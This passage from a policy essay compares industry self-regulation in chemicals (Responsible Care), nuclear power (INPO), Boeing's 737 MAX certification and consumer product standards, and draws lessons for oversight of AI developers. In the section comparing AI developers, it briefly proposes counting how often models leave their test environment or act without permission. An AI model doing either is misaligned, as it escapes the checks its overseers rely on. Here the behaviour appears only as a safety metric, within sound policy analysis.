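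*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership in the scheme cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. That estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by pushing firms to join. This is debatable, because the same pressure may also lead managers to fix hazards such as leaking valves. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

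Companies' own interests probably explain much of the difference. An explosion wrecks the company's plant, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from slow emissions. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical firm did more damage to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed its scheme. Members therefore seem to have gained some protection from one another's accidents. But reassuring investors also relieves pressure on the industry, whether or not its members pollute less.

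In 2005 the trade association began requiring members to get certified by an outside party, but two studies could not detect any benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, but the results still give little reason to expect the Accord's outside auditors to change much by themselves. If an auditor checks only that a company has a process for reducing waste, the company can pass even if it reduces very little.

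The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports better results. According to its *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026), members' rate of recorded injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017. The council also says its members are three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole. These figures may well be accurate, but they do not show what members would have done without the scheme, and worker injuries are again a harm that affects companies directly. The council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) lists falls in several kinds of pollution, mostly measured as "intensity", or pollution relative to output, which can fall even when total emissions rise.

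### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked why some companies keep their promises to regulate themselves and others do not. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and Short and Toffel checked whether facilities that signed up for this self-policing went on to comply better.

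Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, but less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of punishment. Managers who sign to avoid a penalty achieve that as soon as they sign, so they have less reason to follow through than volunteers, who may believe in the idea.

Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on self-policing. It therefore had the least effect on the companies that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

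This should worry supporters of the Accord, whose signatories face considerable political pressure but little inspection. Short and Toffel's results favour more inspection and less political pressure. The comparison is loose, though, because the Clean Air Act sets measurable limits for factories, and few rules like that apply to AI developers.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

The best example of success comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants, though no law required it to. The companies oversee INPO, but they also gave it the authority to press individual members to change, according to an older account from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

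INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026). INPO describes its inspections in a section it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). A team visits each plant roughly every two years. A full peer review has typically involved 18 to 25 experts, who watch the control-room crew handle a simulated emergency, examine maintenance and radiation protection, and compare what they see with INPO's standards and best practice elsewhere. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the results in person.

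Between visits, an INPO manager follows the data from about six plants and sends each one a summary twice a quarter. Strong plants get a smaller team and more independence, while weak ones get a recovery plan and closer supervision. A separate board accredits plants' training programmes and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC considers that the board's standards meet its legal requirement for training, and it can send people to observe the board's work.

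Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained the operators' motives in his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Even a careful operator therefore had reason to worry about how a distant, careless one trained its staff. INPO's president discussed plants' ratings at private meetings of the chief executives, where those with poorly rated plants had to face their peers.

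The Price-Anderson Act also makes operators share losses. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to pay a retrospective premium of up to about $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The nuclear blogger Devanney, who is scornful of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. That is a strong claim, but the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling, also found that INPO's ratings affected what plants paid for insurance.

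Even so, INPO sometimes needed the NRC's help. According to Rees, managers at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, resisted INPO's criticism for years. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that it had no confidence in the company's recovery plan, and the top executives soon left. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox cite his work to explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. They add that INPO had twice chosen to share its own assessment of a plant with the NRC.

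Plants became much more reliable, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by about 2000. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined and researchers have no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators learned from experience. INPO and NRC inspectors both missed years of warning signs at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

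### Boeing's own engineers

Boeing's 737 MAX was subject to mandatory rather than voluntary oversight, because American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers. But the FAA lets manufacturers do much of the certification work. By the time of the MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

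The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down if that sensor indicated the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

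The official investigations describe an independent check that had largely stopped being independent:

- The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without sending the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.
- The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report revealed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew this, and none of them told the agency.
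- In a Boeing survey from 2016 that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees with this authority who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.
- A panel of international regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate.

The law provided four of the five functions of a mandatory assessment: a trigger, detailed content, disclosure to a regulator and the strongest possible consequence, since an aircraft cannot fly passengers without a certificate. The fifth, an independent check, was weak, and the other four did not work without it. A duty to assess AI models could fail in the same way if it let developers' staff certify their own models. Evaluators who work inside a developer could also fail this way if the developer controls their careers.

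Delegation may not be entirely to blame. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades, during which flying became very safe, and it could never hire enough specialists to inspect every part. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over which of the manufacturers' employees could act for it, and banned interference with their work. The FAA also grounded the MAX for 20 months, an example of how a regulator that has missed a danger can still limit the damage if it has the power to stop the product.

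### When US law prefers a voluntary standard

Since 1981, the Consumer Product Safety Act has required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory one if compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury and substantial compliance is likely.

Portable generators give off carbon monoxide, which people cannot see or smell, and each year dozens of Americans die after running one in a garage or too close to a house. By 2018 the industry had two voluntary standards. PGMA G300, from the manufacturers' association, required a sensor that switches the generator off when carbon monoxide builds up. UL 2201, from a private safety organisation, required a shut-off and also limited how much carbon monoxide the engine could produce.

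To check the first condition, the commission's staff simulated the circumstances of 511 past deaths. They estimated that generators meeting PGMA G300 would have prevented about 87% of the deaths, and that those meeting UL 2201 would have prevented nearly all. The commission judged that UL 2201 would adequately reduce the risk and that PGMA G300 would not. But UL 2201 did not meet the second condition because very few manufacturers had adopted it, so the commission proposed a mandatory rule in April 2023.

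The commission could not combine the effectiveness of one standard with the popularity of another. Suppose generators kill 100 people a year. A nearly perfect standard that covered a tenth of generators would save about ten lives, while an 87% effective standard that covered all of them would save 87. Effectiveness and coverage both matter, but a promoter of a voluntary standard will be tempted to quote only the better figure.

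The example also shows two weaknesses in the rule. It can be very slow, since the commission had first announced in 2006 that it was considering regulation. And the staff could estimate the benefit only because they had records of hundreds of deaths to study. No such record exists for pathogens designed with AI, and it would be wrong to wait for one.

The second condition would also need to change to be a fair test for AI, so that it measures how much of the risk a standard covers. When Congress adopted the rule, it indicated that the commission should count complying products rather than complying companies, which makes sense when all generators are about equally dangerous. In the earlier example of six AI developers, five complied (83%), but the one that skipped its biology tests accounted for about nine tenths of the risk.

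Even where the commission relies on a voluntary standard, companies must report dangerous defects, and the commission can seek a recall. The standard replaces only the legal requirements for how the product is built.

### How AI developers compare

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the first chemical study, later listed three features that effective schemes share. They discipline members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, have someone impartial check compliance, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. AI developers can already negotiate in the Frontier Model Forum and at the Accord's regular meetings. Judging by the industries described here, four other conditions seem to matter more: measurable outcomes, losses that companies share, a real power to expel members, and a regulator that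 can step in.

Nuclear operators could measure safety by counting unplanned shutdowns, which were common enough to show a trend and gave warning of more serious events. Possible equivalents for AI include how many times per million tasks a model leaves its test environment or acts without permission. OpenAI and AISI have published figures of roughly this kind, but each laboratory defines and tests such behaviour in its own way, so the figures are hard to compare. The comparison with nuclear power fails for biological weapons, because there may be no small incidents to count before a large one.

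**Shared losses.** An AI disaster would probably bring severe regulation for every developer, so each company has some stake in the others' safety. The incidents of 2026 put pressure on all of them, including those whose models had not caused them. But no AI developer has to pay for another's accident. Congress could change that by copying the Price-Anderson Act. If each of Larch's five rivals owed $2 billion towards any catastrophe that Larch caused, they would have a financial reason to check how well it tests for biological risks.

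They would also be Larch's competitors, which is probably the most important difference from nuclear power. King and Lenox note that regulation limited economic competition between nuclear operators. A utility in Ohio could lend an engineer to one in Georgia for two weeks and lose nothing by helping it run its reactor better. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. To adopt INPO's system of peer inspections, the AI industry would therefore need inspectors with no ties to any developer, who are hard to find. Frontier models also develop too quickly for the two-yearly visits that suit reactors.

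Expulsion is a serious threat only if membership is valuable. A nuclear operator that left INPO would risk its insurance, while a chemical company that left Responsible Care would mainly lose the right to use its logo and attend its meetings. The Accord has no procedure for expelling members, and a company that left could keep selling its models as before. Insurers or federal buyers could make leaving harder by dealing only with members. But antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another, as King and Lenox point out about the chemical industry. Six dominant companies that shut a seventh out of the market would risk a lawsuit even if their safety concerns were sincere, so it would be better for an outside body to decide on expulsions.

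**Some schemes had a regulator that could step in.** The NRC could close Peach Bottom, and the FAA could ground the MAX. Chemical companies also had a regulator, but it enforced pollution laws, not the Responsible Care promises, which went further than the law required. The European Commission can now order a model off the European market, but no one in the US government can stop a release under the June order or the Accord.

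A new AI regulator would also have a harder job than the NRC. A reactor stays where it was built, and the NRC can inspect it at any time, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. For those models, a regulator that acts only after the industry's own scheme has failed would be too late.
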